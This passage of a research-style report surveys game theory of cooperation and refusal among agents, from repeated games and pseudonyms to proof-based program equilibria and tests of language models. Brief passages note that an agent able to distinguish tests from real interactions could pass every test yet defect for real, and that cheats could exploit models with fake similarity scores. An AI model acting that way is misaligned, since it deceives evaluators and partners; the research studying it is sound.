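| Generous tit-for-tat, $g = 2/3$ | Usually cooperate again within a few rounds | Close to 1 | −0.67, 2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Cooperate again after one round of mutual defection | 0.5 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| Refusal for good | Never play again | 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Refusal for one round | Cooperate again after one missed round | 0.67 | −0.25, 1.75 |

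The strategies that recover from mistakes all need longer relationships to deter betrayal, and they all let a constant defector earn more. But an agent that counts defections can do better than any strategy in the table. It can forgive a partner's first two defections and refuse for good after the third, with little risk of losing an honest partner. If honest partners defect by mistake in 1% of rounds, one will defect three or more times in only about one of every 9,000 ten-round runs. A cheat that knows the rule can still betray the agent twice without being refused.

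Agents can also forgive by forgetting past defections. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, model agents that respond to the average of a partner's moves over a limited number of recent rounds, so an old defection eventually stops counting. The agents showed forgiveness in about 88% of cases in a test covering 15,625 parameter settings, which mainly confirms that the rules work as designed. In the model, low trust also weakens an agent's response to its partner's behaviour, even when returning cooperation would be in its interest.

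### Leaving for a new partner

So far B has had no other partner available. Now suppose that either agent can end the relationship, and that an agent without a partner is paired in the next round with a random stranger who knows nothing about its past. If strangers always begin by cooperating, B loses nothing when A leaves, because B can earn 3 from a new stranger every round.

Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2008), in *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, prove that a population in which everyone cooperates with new partners from the first round is never in equilibrium, because a player who defected on each new partner and then left would earn the highest payoff in the game every time.

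Deterrence returns if starting over is costly. Suppose that new partners always sit out their first round together, earning 0.5 each, and cooperate from the second round on. If B betrays A, it gains 1 now. In the next round it earns 0.5 with a stranger, whereas it would have earned 2 with A if their relationship had survived, which has probability $\delta$. From then on B earns the same either way. Betrayal therefore stops paying when

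$$1.5\,\delta \ge 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta \ge \frac{2}{3}.$$

The waiting round also lowers honest agents' payoffs, because relationships sometimes end for innocent reasons, such as a partner shutting down, and the partner left behind must then wait out a round just as a betrayer would. At a continuation probability of 2/3, relationships last three rounds on average, including the waiting round, so everyone averages 1.5 instead of 2. At 0.95, everyone averages about 1.93.

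A longer wait can deter betrayal in shorter relationships, but it uses up most of the gain from cooperation. With two rounds of waiting, the threshold falls to about 0.46, where agents would average only 0.81. No wait, however long, deters betrayal below 0.4, the threshold for permanent refusal in a fixed pair. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara find the same pattern in their model, where new partners defect on each other for a while instead of refusing. Cooperation in that model always requires more patience than in a pair that cannot separate.

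They also find that not everyone has to wait before cooperating. In one numerical example, an agent gets 55 from mutual cooperation, 60 from betraying a cooperator, 0 from mutual defection and −1 from being betrayed, and a pair survives each round with a probability of about 0.9. In one stable population, roughly 88% cooperate with strangers at once and 12% defect in the first round and cooperate afterwards. When the two kinds meet, the cautious agent exploits the trusting one and they separate. Both kinds still average about 54 a round, compared with just under 50 if everyone were cautious. The risk of a bad match gives agents a reason to keep a good partner, so mixed behaviour partly replaces a waiting period, with a smaller loss of payoff.

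*Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows* (Ghosh and Ray, 1996) studies a community in which some players care only about the present and nobody knows anyone else's past. In equilibrium, new partners go through a testing phase and cooperate if the test succeeds. Ray writes in his summary of the paper that the short-sighted players make cooperation possible because they make it harder to start a new relationship.

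The donation game shows how this can work even without a testing phase. Suppose that a share $m$ of unattached agents are cheats, that everyone else cooperates with strangers at once, and that honest pairs stay together for a very long time. An agent looking for an honest partner meets $m/(1-m)$ cheats on average before it finds one, and each costs it 3, since it earns −1 instead of 2. Betraying a stranger brings in 1 but throws away a good partner with probability $1-m$, for an expected loss of

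$$(1-m) \times \frac{3m}{1-m} = 3m.$$

Agents therefore do better by being honest with strangers if at least a third of the unattached agents are cheats. The share of cheats in the whole population can be much smaller, because cheats keep returning to the pool of unattached agents while honest ones stay with their partners. A population that removed its cheats would also lose this deterrent, and agents would again gain by betraying a partner and leaving for a new one.

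Rob and Yang (2005), in *Long-Term Relationships as Safeguards*, add unconditional cooperators to a similar mixture of players. They find that the freedom to stay or leave makes cooperation easier even when players have no information about strangers, and that observation errors do not destabilise it. In *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters*, partners who have reached the cooperative stage can write each other letters. Nobody can verify the letters, but having one is enough to shorten the wait before cooperating with the next partner.

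### New names for old cheats

Agents could be less wary of strangers if they could look up what a stranger had done before. But a public record deters cheating only if a cheat cannot escape it by taking a new name, a practice known as whitewashing. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) points out that this may take only a few keystrokes on the internet. It describes a supposed fifteen-year-old who spent months deceiving an online support group for parents of premature babies. After the deception came to light, many parents stopped posting, members had to prove that they were such parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

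In Friedman and Resnick's model, players meet at random and can see the complete history of any name. A player scores 1 for mutual cooperation, 2 for betraying a cooperator, −1 for being betrayed and 0 for mutual defection. In every round, a share $\alpha$ of the players leaves permanently and new players replace them. If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous round, and the only losses come from mistakes. This fails if players can freely take new names, because a player who cheats can return as a newcomer.

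What still works is a convention that Friedman and Resnick call paying your dues. Newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect on them in return, just often enough to make a fresh start unattractive. This happens in practice as well. Among traders of cards for the game *Magic*, the one without a reputation sends its card first and takes the risk that nothing comes back. The average payoff under this convention is about

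$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha},$$

or 0.95 if a tenth of the players leave each round. Over a lifetime, each player loses about half of what one round of cooperation is worth. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes no equilibrium does appreciably better. It is tempting to distrust newcomers only after a round in which someone has cheated, but in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

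Dues are unfair to newcomers, but they waste less than refusal. In this report's running example, a newcomer who expects a long stay must lose about 1 unit on entry, or it would gain by changing its name. Veterans can impose that loss through dues, by defecting on a third of newcomers, or by refusing two thirds of them. A game in which the veteran defects creates 2 units less than mutual cooperation, and a refused game creates 3 less, so dues waste an average of 0.67 units per newcomer and refusal wastes 2. Refusal wastes more because the veteran loses too.

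An entry fee would also discourage name changes, and it wastes nothing if it only moves money from one player to another. But if players differ in wealth, a fee high enough to deter the rich keeps the poor out. Friedman and Resnick prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. A trusted intermediary issues each player one certificate per community, using a form of encryption that prevents the intermediary from learning which name the player will use. A player can then stay anonymous but can't start over, and the others can safely defect on anyone without a certificate. *Credit and Anonymity* (Schneider and Taudien, 2024) constructs equilibria in which lenders give unsecured credit to borrowers who may each use several pseudonyms, so easily created names do not rule out cooperation even where people expect them to.

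### Punishment by contagion

Wolitzky notes that when everyone sees every move, the patience that grim trigger requires does not increase with the number of players. At the other extreme, agents meet at random, cannot recognise each other and see only their own games. Nobody can then single out a cheat, so cooperation might seem impossible.

The economist Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation even among agents who can't recognize one another. In what game theorists call a contagion equilibrium, each agent cooperates until somebody defects on it, and from then on defects on everyone. Its victims do the same. An agent that hasn't yet met a defection stays untouched only if its next partner is also untouched, so the share of untouched agents roughly squares each round. In a population of 1,000, one defection reaches almost everyone in about 13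 rounds, and in a population of a million in about 24. The first defector eventually suffers too. With this report's payoffs, 1,000 agents and no option to refuse a partner, the threat works if the continuation probability is about 0.9 or more.

A mistake spreads defection just as a betrayal does. *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) quotes Kandori conceding that innocent players necessarily suffer and that a little noise destroys cooperation entirely. He suggested that this may be why such norms are rare. The threat to retaliate may also not be credible, because an agent that meets one of the first defectors knows that almost everyone else is still cooperating, and may do better to keep cooperating and slow the spread.

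Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, addressed both problems by adding a public signal, a random event that everyone sees. Whenever it occurs, all agents go back to cooperating, regardless of their history. This makes punishment temporary, and the designer can set the signal's frequency so that an agent is only just deterred from starting a wave of defection. Once a wave has begun, an agent loses less by defecting because others are already spreading it, so agents who meet a defection are willing to pass it on. In the example with 1,000 agents and a continuation probability of 0.99, a signal in about one round out of ten leaves just enough punishment, and a wave lasts ten rounds on average instead of forever. Ellison also found a version without a public signal, in which agents use the round number to coordinate.

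This solution works only if mistakes are rare across the whole population. If 1,000 agents make a total of one mistake every 1,000 rounds, waves of defection take up about 1% of the time. If they make one every round, a new wave begins as soon as the signal ends the previous one, and an agent that expects a new wave whatever it does has little reason to cooperate.

Agents that always defect do more damage than mistakes. Sugaya and Wolitzky suppose that every agent has the same small, independent chance of being such a "bad apple". They prove that in an anonymous population, cooperation disappears as the population grows, however patient the agents are and whatever strategies they use. A rational agent can always imitate a bad apple, and it is deterred only if one more defector would noticeably reduce cooperation for everyone. But the number of bad apples in a large population could fall anywhere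 in a wide range, and cooperation cannot drop noticeably with each additional one because it would soon reach zero.

Dividing a population into separate groups can protect some cooperation that would otherwise vanish, but it ends all trade between groups. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that the best group size is roughly one divided by the chance that a member is a bad apple. If that chance is 1%, the best size is about 100. Larger groups offer more opportunities to trade but are more likely to contain a bad apple, which under contagion ruins cooperation for the whole group. Even at the best size, only about 37% of groups have no bad apples.

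Being able to recognise partners helps mainly when the same two agents meet often, because they can then use grim trigger with each other and ignore everyone else. In a population so large that any given pair rarely meets, cooperation still collapses unless agents can tell one another who has defected, which the theory of reputation covers.

### Too many equilibria

The thresholds in this section show when cooperation is possible, but meeting them doesn't guarantee it. If A and B both always refuse, neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone, so permanent refusal is an equilibrium at any continuation probability. Unequal arrangements are also possible. Suppose A cooperates in every round while B defects in every third one, and both refuse for good if either departs from this pattern. A averages about 1 per round and B about 2.3. If the continuation probability is at least 0.8, A does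 better by accepting this arrangement than by ending it.

Game theorists can rule out some equilibria by testing whether a few newcomers could upset them. In Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's model, a population of hit-and-run players is in equilibrium, but a small group that defects once and then cooperates with its own kind would earn more and spread. If newcomers can also recognise each other by an unfamiliar greeting, then among equilibria in which everyone behaves alike, only the one with the shortest workable waiting period passes a somewhat stricter test. These results depend on more successful strategies spreading, and they don't explain how agents that have just met would settle on one equilibrium.

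Wolitzky credits the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis with naming this difficulty the "missing choreographer" problem. It may well be worse in larger groups, but he knows of no work on this for repeated games. Agents can fail to cooperate even if each follows a rule that works well among agents using that same rule. Suppose A withholds cooperation for one round with every new partner, and B does so for two. In the second round, A is ready to cooperate but B refuses. Following its rule, A takes this as a bad sign and leaves, although B would have cooperated in the third round.

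## Theory of agents that predict each other

A long relationship can deter betrayal, but agents that meet only once have no future dealings to lose. They could still cooperate if each based its choice on a prediction of what the other would do. Programs are well suited to this because one program can read another's code before acting.

Each agent is predicting a choice that depends on the other agent's prediction. Suppose A and B both follow the rule "cooperate if I predict that my partner will, and otherwise refuse". If both predict cooperation, both cooperate, and if both predict refusal, both refuse, so their predictions are correct either way. They earn 2 each if they cooperate and 0.5 each if they refuse. Better forecasting can't help them move from refusal to cooperation, because their forecasts are already correct.

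### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier proposed a rule of this kind for people in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone it expects to be disposed to do the same, and defects against everyone else. A straightforward maximiser always takes whichever action benefits it most, so it defects in any prisoner's dilemma played only once. If people could see each other's dispositions, constrained maximisers would do better, because only they would find partners willing to cooperate.

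The obvious objection is that dispositions are hard to read, and that a straightforward maximiser has every reason to look like a constrained one. Gauthier replied that people only need to read each other well enough. The donation game without refusal shows how well that is. Let $r$ be the share of constrained maximisers, $s$ the chance that two of them recognise each other, and $e$ the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools one. Constrained maximisers earn more when

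$$2rs - (1-r)e > 3re, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \frac{s}{e} > 1 + \frac{1}{2r}.$$

If half the population is constrained, constrained agents must recognise each other more than twice as often as cheats fool them. If only a tenth is constrained, they must recognise each other more than six times as often as they are fooled, so the disposition has trouble spreading when it is rare.

### Programs that read each other

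In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz modeled players with readable dispositions by having each player submit a program. Each program receives the other's code and then chooses a move. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz's simplest example is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Players who both submit it earn 2 each. If one of them submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 0, so two copies form a program equilibrium.

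Letting programs read each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that every equilibrium of the original game in which players don't randomize their moves is also an equilibrium when programs play the game. Two programs that always defect are therefore in equilibrium.

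Exact matching also excludes harmless partners. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that such a program will defect against a copy of itself that differs by a single comment. If agents refused every partner that failed this test, an update that changed one comment in half of them would split the population into two groups that refused each other, even though all the agents followed the same rule.

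### How a proof can end the regress

Mihály Bárász and colleagues replaced matching with proof in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a formal proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise.

FairBot cooperates with its own copy, which follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. This is hard to see because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove, and so on. The regress seems endless, which would leave both programs without a proof and make both defect.

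The theorem is about statements that would be true if there were a proof of them. Write $\Box P$ for "there is a proof of $P$" and $\vdash$ for "the proof system can prove". Then

$$\text{if } \vdash (\Box P \to P), \text{ then } \vdash P.$$

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) applies this to FairBot by letting $P$ be "FairBot cooperates with its copy". If there were a proof of $P$, FairBot would find it and cooperate, which would make $P$ true. The proof system can prove this implication from FairBot's code alone, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove $P$. Both programs find that proof and cooperate.

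This can look like a trick, but the argument behind it is short. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, outline it in four steps, which in a little more detail are:

1. Write a sentence Ψ that says "if there is a proof of this sentence, the two programs will cooperate". Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves.
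2. Suppose there is a proof of Ψ. Then the system can prove what Ψ says, and it can also prove that Ψ has a proof. Together these give a proof that the programs will cooperate.
3. The programs cooperate if there is a proof that they will. So if Ψ has a proof, they cooperate. But that is exactly what Ψ says, so this reasoning proves Ψ.
4. Ψ now has a proof, so by step 2 there is a proof that the programs will cooperate. They find it and do so.

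At no point does either program have to trace the other's reasoning about its own reasoning, so the regress never begins.

The original FairBot had unlimited time to search for proofs. Critch proved that a version of Löb's theorem holds for programs that consider only proofs of up to $k$ characters, as long as $k is large enough. Trying every string of that length would still take impossibly long. Critch and colleagues note that two programs could finish in a fraction of a second if they tried the known proof first, but leave building a working version as an open problem.

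These theorems concern programs whose code a proof system can analyse, which in practice excludes the neural networks behind language models. Critch and colleagues conjecture that similar results hold for any agent that can reason about how it forms beliefs. *Parametric Open Source Games* (2026) extends program games to agents described by continuous parameters, such as neural networks, without using proofs.

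### Simulating the partner

A program could also run its partner's code to predict its move. But if two programs each simulated the other, neither would finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a solution by the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, in which a program cooperates outright with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise simulates its partner and copies the partner's move. When two such programs meet, each run starts another with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so the chain ends after an average of $1/\varepsilon$ runs, or 20 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. The last program in the chain cooperates outright and each earlier one copies the program it simulated, so both programs always cooperate.

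The chain of simulations resembles a repeated game, with $1-\varepsilon$ as the continuation probability. In the donation game, defecting against this program doesn't raise a player's payoff as long as $1-\varepsilon$ is at least 1/3, the same threshold as for tit-for-tat. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, the program cooperates with a constant defector in one game out of twenty and loses only 0.05 per game on average.

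With three players, the method's simulations multiply without end. A program that simulates both of the others starts an average of 1.9 new runs, and each of those starts an average of 1.9 more.

Two agents don't have to use the same method to cooperate. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld's program and proof-based versions of FairBot cooperate with each other. This is a large improvement on exact matching, where an agent cooperates only with a copy of its own program.

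### A cautious rule and a trusting rule

Critch and colleagues compare two rules that differ in what an agent does when it finds no proof about its partner's choice. Under the cautious rule, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), an agent defects unless it can prove that its partner will cooperate. This is FairBot with proofs limited to $k$ characters. Under the trusting rule, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), an agent cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect. Two agents that follow the trusting rule seem more likely to cooperate with each other than two that follow the cautious rule, because they cooperate by default.

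Critch and colleagues prove that if $k$ is large enough, two agents that follow the cautious rule cooperate, while two that follow the trusting rule defect. About 95% of the roughly 100 computer science students and academics they asked guessed that two cautious agents would defect.

Both results come from Löb's theorem. For the trusting rule, let $P$ be "this program defects against its copy". If there were a proof of $P$, the program would find it and defect, which would make $P$ true. By Löb's theorem, $P$ therefore has a proof, so both programs find it and defect. The same argument works for cooperation, so the outcome depends on what an agent does once it has found a proof. The default action that makes one rule look kinder is never used, because the search succeeds.

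The default does matter if $k$ is small. With a limit of 10 characters, an agent that follows the trusting rule cooperates even with a program that always defects, because the proof that the program defects is longer than that. With a limit of a billion characters, the agent finds the proof and defects. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other could similarly reason their way into mutual defection if they opened their procedures to inspection. They therefore advise such institutions to adopt the cautious rule first.

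As long as the proof system proves only true statements, an agent that follows the cautious rule never cooperates with a defector, and one that follows the trusting rule never defects on a cooperator. Critch and colleagues could only conjecture what happens when these two agents meet. Duclaux and colleagues settle the question for a proof system of their own. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each rule into the other, and their proof system treats the two words alike, so the agents must make opposite moves. Since the cautious agent never cooperates with a defector, it must defect while the trusting agent cooperates. The cautious agent earns 3 and the trusting agent earns −1.

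Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight programs, including both rules, with the same payoffs as the donation game. Programs that earned more than average became more common. Every population that started from a random mixture ended in full cooperation. In most of them, the cautious program survived alongside an unconditional cooperator and a version of tit-for-tat, though in some it was the only survivor. These results depend on which programs were included, and a few of the outcomes rest on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, about 96% of populations reached full cooperation.

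A third rule in Critch and colleagues' paper is meant to pre-empt exploitation. An agent that follows it defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, my partner will defect". Critch and colleagues thought that this agent would cooperate with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues use Löb's theorem to show that it defects. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. A proof that the agent will defect would therefore also prove the statement, whatever the partner is like, and so make the agent defect.

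### What changes if agents can refuse

In all of these models, defection is the only alternative to cooperation. Critch and colleagues mention games with a third move only as an open problem, and the third move in their example is more harmful than defection. But their version of Löb's theorem applies whenever a proof of a statement would make the statement true, so it shows what would change if agents could refuse a partner.

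Suppose an agent follows the cautious rule but, when it finds no proof of cooperation, refuses instead of defecting. It still cooperates with its copy, by the same argument as before. But an honest partner whose code is too complex to analyse now gets 0.5 instead of −1.

The trusting rule gives the opposite result. An agent with this rule cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect, in which case it refuses. A proof that its copy will defect would make it refuse rather than defect, so the prediction no longer makes itself true. Because an agent with this rule never defects, a sound proof system can't prove that it will. Neither copy finds such a proof, so both cooperate.

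This works only if expected defection is the agent's sole reason to refuse a partner. If it also refuses partners that it expects to refuse, the prediction "this program refuses its copy" is self-fulfilling, and both agents refuse. The extra caution gains nothing, because A gets 0.5 when its partner refuses, whether or not A refuses too.

| Rule | What two copies do, if $k$ is large | Payoff to each |
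|---|---|---|
| Defect unless you can prove that your partner will cooperate | Cooperate | 2 |
| Cooperate unless you can prove that your partner will defect, then defect | Defect | 0 |
| Refuse unless you can prove that your partner will cooperate | Cooperate | 2 |
| Cooperate unless you can prove that your partner will defect, then refuse | Cooperate | 2 |
| Cooperate unless you can prove that your partner will defect or refuse, then refuse | Refuse | 0.5 |

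Two agents that never defect can still fail to deal with each other. Suppose A refuses to deal unless it can prove that B will cooperate, while B cooperates unless it can prove that A will defect, in which case B refuses. Since A never defects, B will find no proof that it does, so B will cooperate. But A must prove this in advance, which means proving that B's search will find nothing. Duclaux and colleagues analyse a similar pair and find that such a proof may be longer than the limit on B's search. Whether A can find it under the same limit depends on an open problem. If A can't, it refuses a partner that would have cooperated. A high enough limit for A would fix this, because the proof exists at some length.

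### Cooperation between similar agents

Agents may know only roughly how alike they are. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld and colleagues study agents that see a single number measuring how much their policies differ. An agent can cooperate if the number is below a threshold and defect if it is above. Two agents with this policy can be in equilibrium, because switching to defection would make one less similar to its partner and raise the number, which could lead the partner to defect too.

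The number has to reflect changes in a program's move. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always change its program's move without changing what the other player sees, cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma is no longer an equilibrium. This result makes the objection to Gauthier precise. Their example is an agent that others know only through tests. If it can tell a test from a real interaction, it can pass every test and still defect in real interactions.

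Similarity can also affect an agent's reasoning directly. If A and B usually decide alike, A may decide to cooperate because doing so is evidence that B will too. This reasoning is valid under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory, since A's choice doesn't cause B's.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) turns the evidential version into an equilibrium concept. An agent that considers changing its move assumes that its partner would make the same change with probability $s$. In the donation game, an agent that switches from mutual cooperation to defection then expects a payoff of $3(1-s)$ instead of 2, so cooperation is stable if $s$ is at least 1/3. When $s = 0$, the concept reduces to ordinary Nash equilibrium.

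Mutual refusal is unstable whenever the agents' similarity is above zero, because an agent that switches to cooperating gains if its partner also switches, and still gets 0.5 if its partner keeps refusing.

### Tests with language models

Language models can often predict what a program will do by reading its code, but without the certainty of a proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when they removed comments and class names, and 84% when they replaced nearly all names with meaningless strings. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

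An accuracy of 88% may not be high enough to justify refusal. If o4-mini misclassified honest programs and cheats at the same rate, refusing every partner it flagged would be worthwhile in a single donation game only if more than 12% of partners were cheats.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other over ten stages. Each copy could see its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The programs inspected each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, when they mostly responded to earlier moves. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, many became simple variants of tit-for-tat, so the models relied mainly on the ordinary reciprocity of repeated games, even with full access to code.

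The researchers then used the average payoffs to simulate which kinds of agent would spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of agents told to avoid deception and a population told to deceive were each stable. In a more complex game about collecting coins, agents told only to maximise their score displaced both kinds. Players in these two-player games couldn't refuse a partner, so the results don't show whether the models would refuse to play with each other.

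Kundu and colleagues told nine models that they were about to play a single prisoner's dilemma, and gave them a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other agent was to them. Without a score, all but the oldest model, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. With a score, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating once it reached a level between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, and in its written reasoning it tended to treat the other agent's choice as independent of its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% but never at 100%. When models cooperated, they usually cited their own payoff in their reasoning, and seldom the good of both players.

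It made hardly any difference to the models whether the researchers said the score measured moral judgement, personality or everyday interests. Some models, including Gemini 3 Flash, cooperated even when told that the score compared random coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 largely discounted such scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when told that their coin tosses matched perfectly. A cheat could therefore exploit many of these models by presenting a high score. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde lists similarity signals alongside contracts and mediators as ways to support cooperation, but warns that agents tend to overestimate how similar they are to other models.

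### Does similarity divide a population?

Cooperating only with similar agents can divide a population even if no agent would cheat. Suppose ten agents come from two families of five, with a similarity of 90% within each family and 50% between them. If every agent refuses partners less than 70% similar to itself, the two families stop dealing with each other, just as they would under exact matching.

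The damage is harder to see when similarity changes gradually. Suppose the ten agents stand in a line, and the similarity between two agents falls by 10 points for each step between them. With the same threshold, each agent plays only with those up to three steps away. All ten still belong to one connected group, but 21 of the 45 pairs never play.

Kundu and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of similarity measure could determine whether a mixed population of language models divides. They calculated real similarity scores for five models and had the models play each other. When the scores came from questions about morality or personality, the models earned over 70% of the possible gain from cooperation. When the scores came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the same models defected almost every time, treating their different answers as a reason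 not to cooperate. When the models instead judged their similarity on the exam by reading each other's answers and explanations, they earned about 62% of the possible gain.

Proof-based rules lead agents to cooperate with a different set of partners. An agent that follows the cautious rule cooperates with its copies, with unconditional cooperators and with many agents of quite different design, provided it can prove that they will cooperate. It still won't cooperate with honest agents whose code it can't analyse, however similar they are to it.

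## Theory of reputation: when refusal is judged fair

In a large population, most partners are strangers, so an agent has no past dealings with them from which to predict their behavior. It can still judge a stranger by how that stranger has treated others, and treating partners on this basis is called indirect reciprocity. In direct reciprocity, such as tit-for-tat, an agent responds only to how the partner has treated it. Under indirect reciprocity, an agent that betrays one partner can lose the cooperation of agents it has never met.

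Agents need a rule for turning past behaviour into a reputation. Refusals are hard to judge because an agent that turns a partner away may be avoiding a cheat or wronging an honest agent, and an observer who sees only the refusal can't tell which.

### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, simulated 100 players who met in random pairs. In each pair, one player, the donor, could give up $c$ of its own payoff to give the other, the recipient, a benefit $b$, or do nothing, as in one half of a donation game. Every player had a public image score that started at 0, rose by one when the player helped and fell by one when it withheld help. Players helped anyone whose score was at least $k$, a threshold that varied from player to player, and players with higher payoffs left more offspring.

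Each player took part in only 2.5 interactions per generation on average, so direct reciprocity could not work. Even so, after 166 generations every player in one run used $k = 0$, which means helping anyone whose score isn't negative. When offspring occasionally switched strategy at random, cooperation came and went in cycles. Discriminating players displaced defectors. Players who helped everyone then spread by chance, because they did as well as the discriminating players, and defectors returned to exploit them.

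Nowak and Sigmund also worked out how much players need to know about each other. If a player knows the score of a share $q$ of the population, discriminating players can resist defectors only if

$$q > \frac{c}{b}.$$

With $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, that is one third, the same as the continuation probability that grim trigger needs. Knowing a partner's record can therefore replace the prospect of meeting it again. Players must also interact often enough for a bad score to hurt them. Here that means more than two rounds on average if everyone knows every score, and more than five if $q$ is one half. Cooperation is harder to sustain in large populations. When about ten onlookers saw each interaction, cooperative strategies made up 90% of a population of 20 but only 18% of a population of 100.

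Image scoring has a serious flaw because it again treats refusing out of distrust the same as refusing out of greed, and lowers the donor's score by a point either way. In Nowak and Sigmund's simplified model, an agent's record is good if it helped on its last turn and bad if it didn't. Suppose that in this model A, B and C are honest and D is a cheat with a bad record.

1. A meets D and withholds help, so A's record becomes bad.
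2. B meets A, sees the bad record and withholds help, so B's record becomes bad.
3. C meets B and does the same, so C's record becomes bad.

All three honest agents now have the same reputation as D, although A did nothing worse than refuse to help a known cheat. A would have been better off helping D, because it would have lost 1 but received the 3 that B was ready to give.

In this model every honest donor ends up with the same record as its recipient, because it helps good recipients and refuses bad ones. In a group of ten with one cheat, where each honest agent acts as donor once per round, the share of honest agents with a good record falls by a ninth each round on average and halves in about six rounds. Without any cheats, the share still halves in about 69 rounds if 1% of attempts to help fail. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later models confirmed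 that image scoring doesn't keep cooperation stable once agents make such errors.

If agents have a separate move for refusing, the record could list betrayals and ignore refusals. A would then keep its good record after turning D away, and the chain would never start. This works in the full donation game because an agent that refuses an honest partner gets 0.5 instead of 2. It fails wherever withholding help saves the donor something, because a cheat could pass off every defection as a refusal.

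### Judging a refusal by who was refused

The economist Robert Sugden proposed a different remedy in 1986. Under his standing rule, a donor loses its good standing only if it withholds help from a recipient in good standing. A can now refuse D and keep its good standing, so B helps A, C helps B, and the agents refuse only D.

Game theorists call image scoring a first-order rule because the judgment depends only on what the donor did. A second-order rule also considers the recipient's reputation, which allows what *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) calls justified punishment. A third-order rule adds the donor's own previous reputation. If reputations can only be good or bad, there are 4,096 ways to pair a third-order rule for judging donors with a rule for deciding whom to help. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all of them and found eight, now known as the leading eight, that sustain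 cooperation and resist defectors.

A third-order rule has to give a verdict in eight situations, since the donor may be good or bad, the recipient may be good or bad, and the donor may help or not. The leading eight agree on five of these:

- Any donor who helps a good recipient becomes good, so a bad agent can redeem itself.
- Any donor who withholds help from a good recipient becomes bad.
- A good donor who withholds help from a bad recipient stays good.

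The other three situations all involve bad recipients. Each allows two verdicts, which gives $2^3 = 8$ rules.

### When observers disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed public assessment, in which all agents share one opinion of each agent. Under private assessment, each observer keeps its own record, and the records can differ. Suppose A misperceives something B did and rates B as bad. When A next meets B, it withholds help. Everyone else rates B as good, so they judge the refusal unjustified and rate A as bad. C then meets A and withholds help. A still considers itself good, so it rates C as bad too. All three agents are honest and follow the same rule, but a single misperception has led to two refusals and several disagreements.

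Disagreements multiply fastest under stern judging, the strictest second-order rule among the eight. It approves of agents who help good recipients and refuse bad ones, and condemns everyone else, including those who help a bad recipient. Two observers who disagree about the recipient therefore always reach opposite verdicts on the donor. Suppose both see every interaction and each misperceives a share $\varepsilon$ of them. After every agent has acted $n$ times, the share of agents they disagree about is

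$$\frac{1 - (1-2\varepsilon)^{2n}}{2}.$$

With an error rate of 5%, they disagree about 9.5% of agents after one turn each, 33% after five and 44% after ten. The share approaches 50%, the level expected if they formed their opinions at random.

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested all eight rules under these conditions in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*. The donor and recipient always saw the donor's choice, and every other player had a 90% chance of seeing it. Anyone who saw it misread it 5% of the time, independently of the others. The researchers then let 50 players imitate whoever earned more, with $b = 5$ and $c = 1$. Each player could follow one of the eight rules, help everyone or help no one. The table gives each rule's verdict in the three disputed situations and the share of time players used it in the long run.

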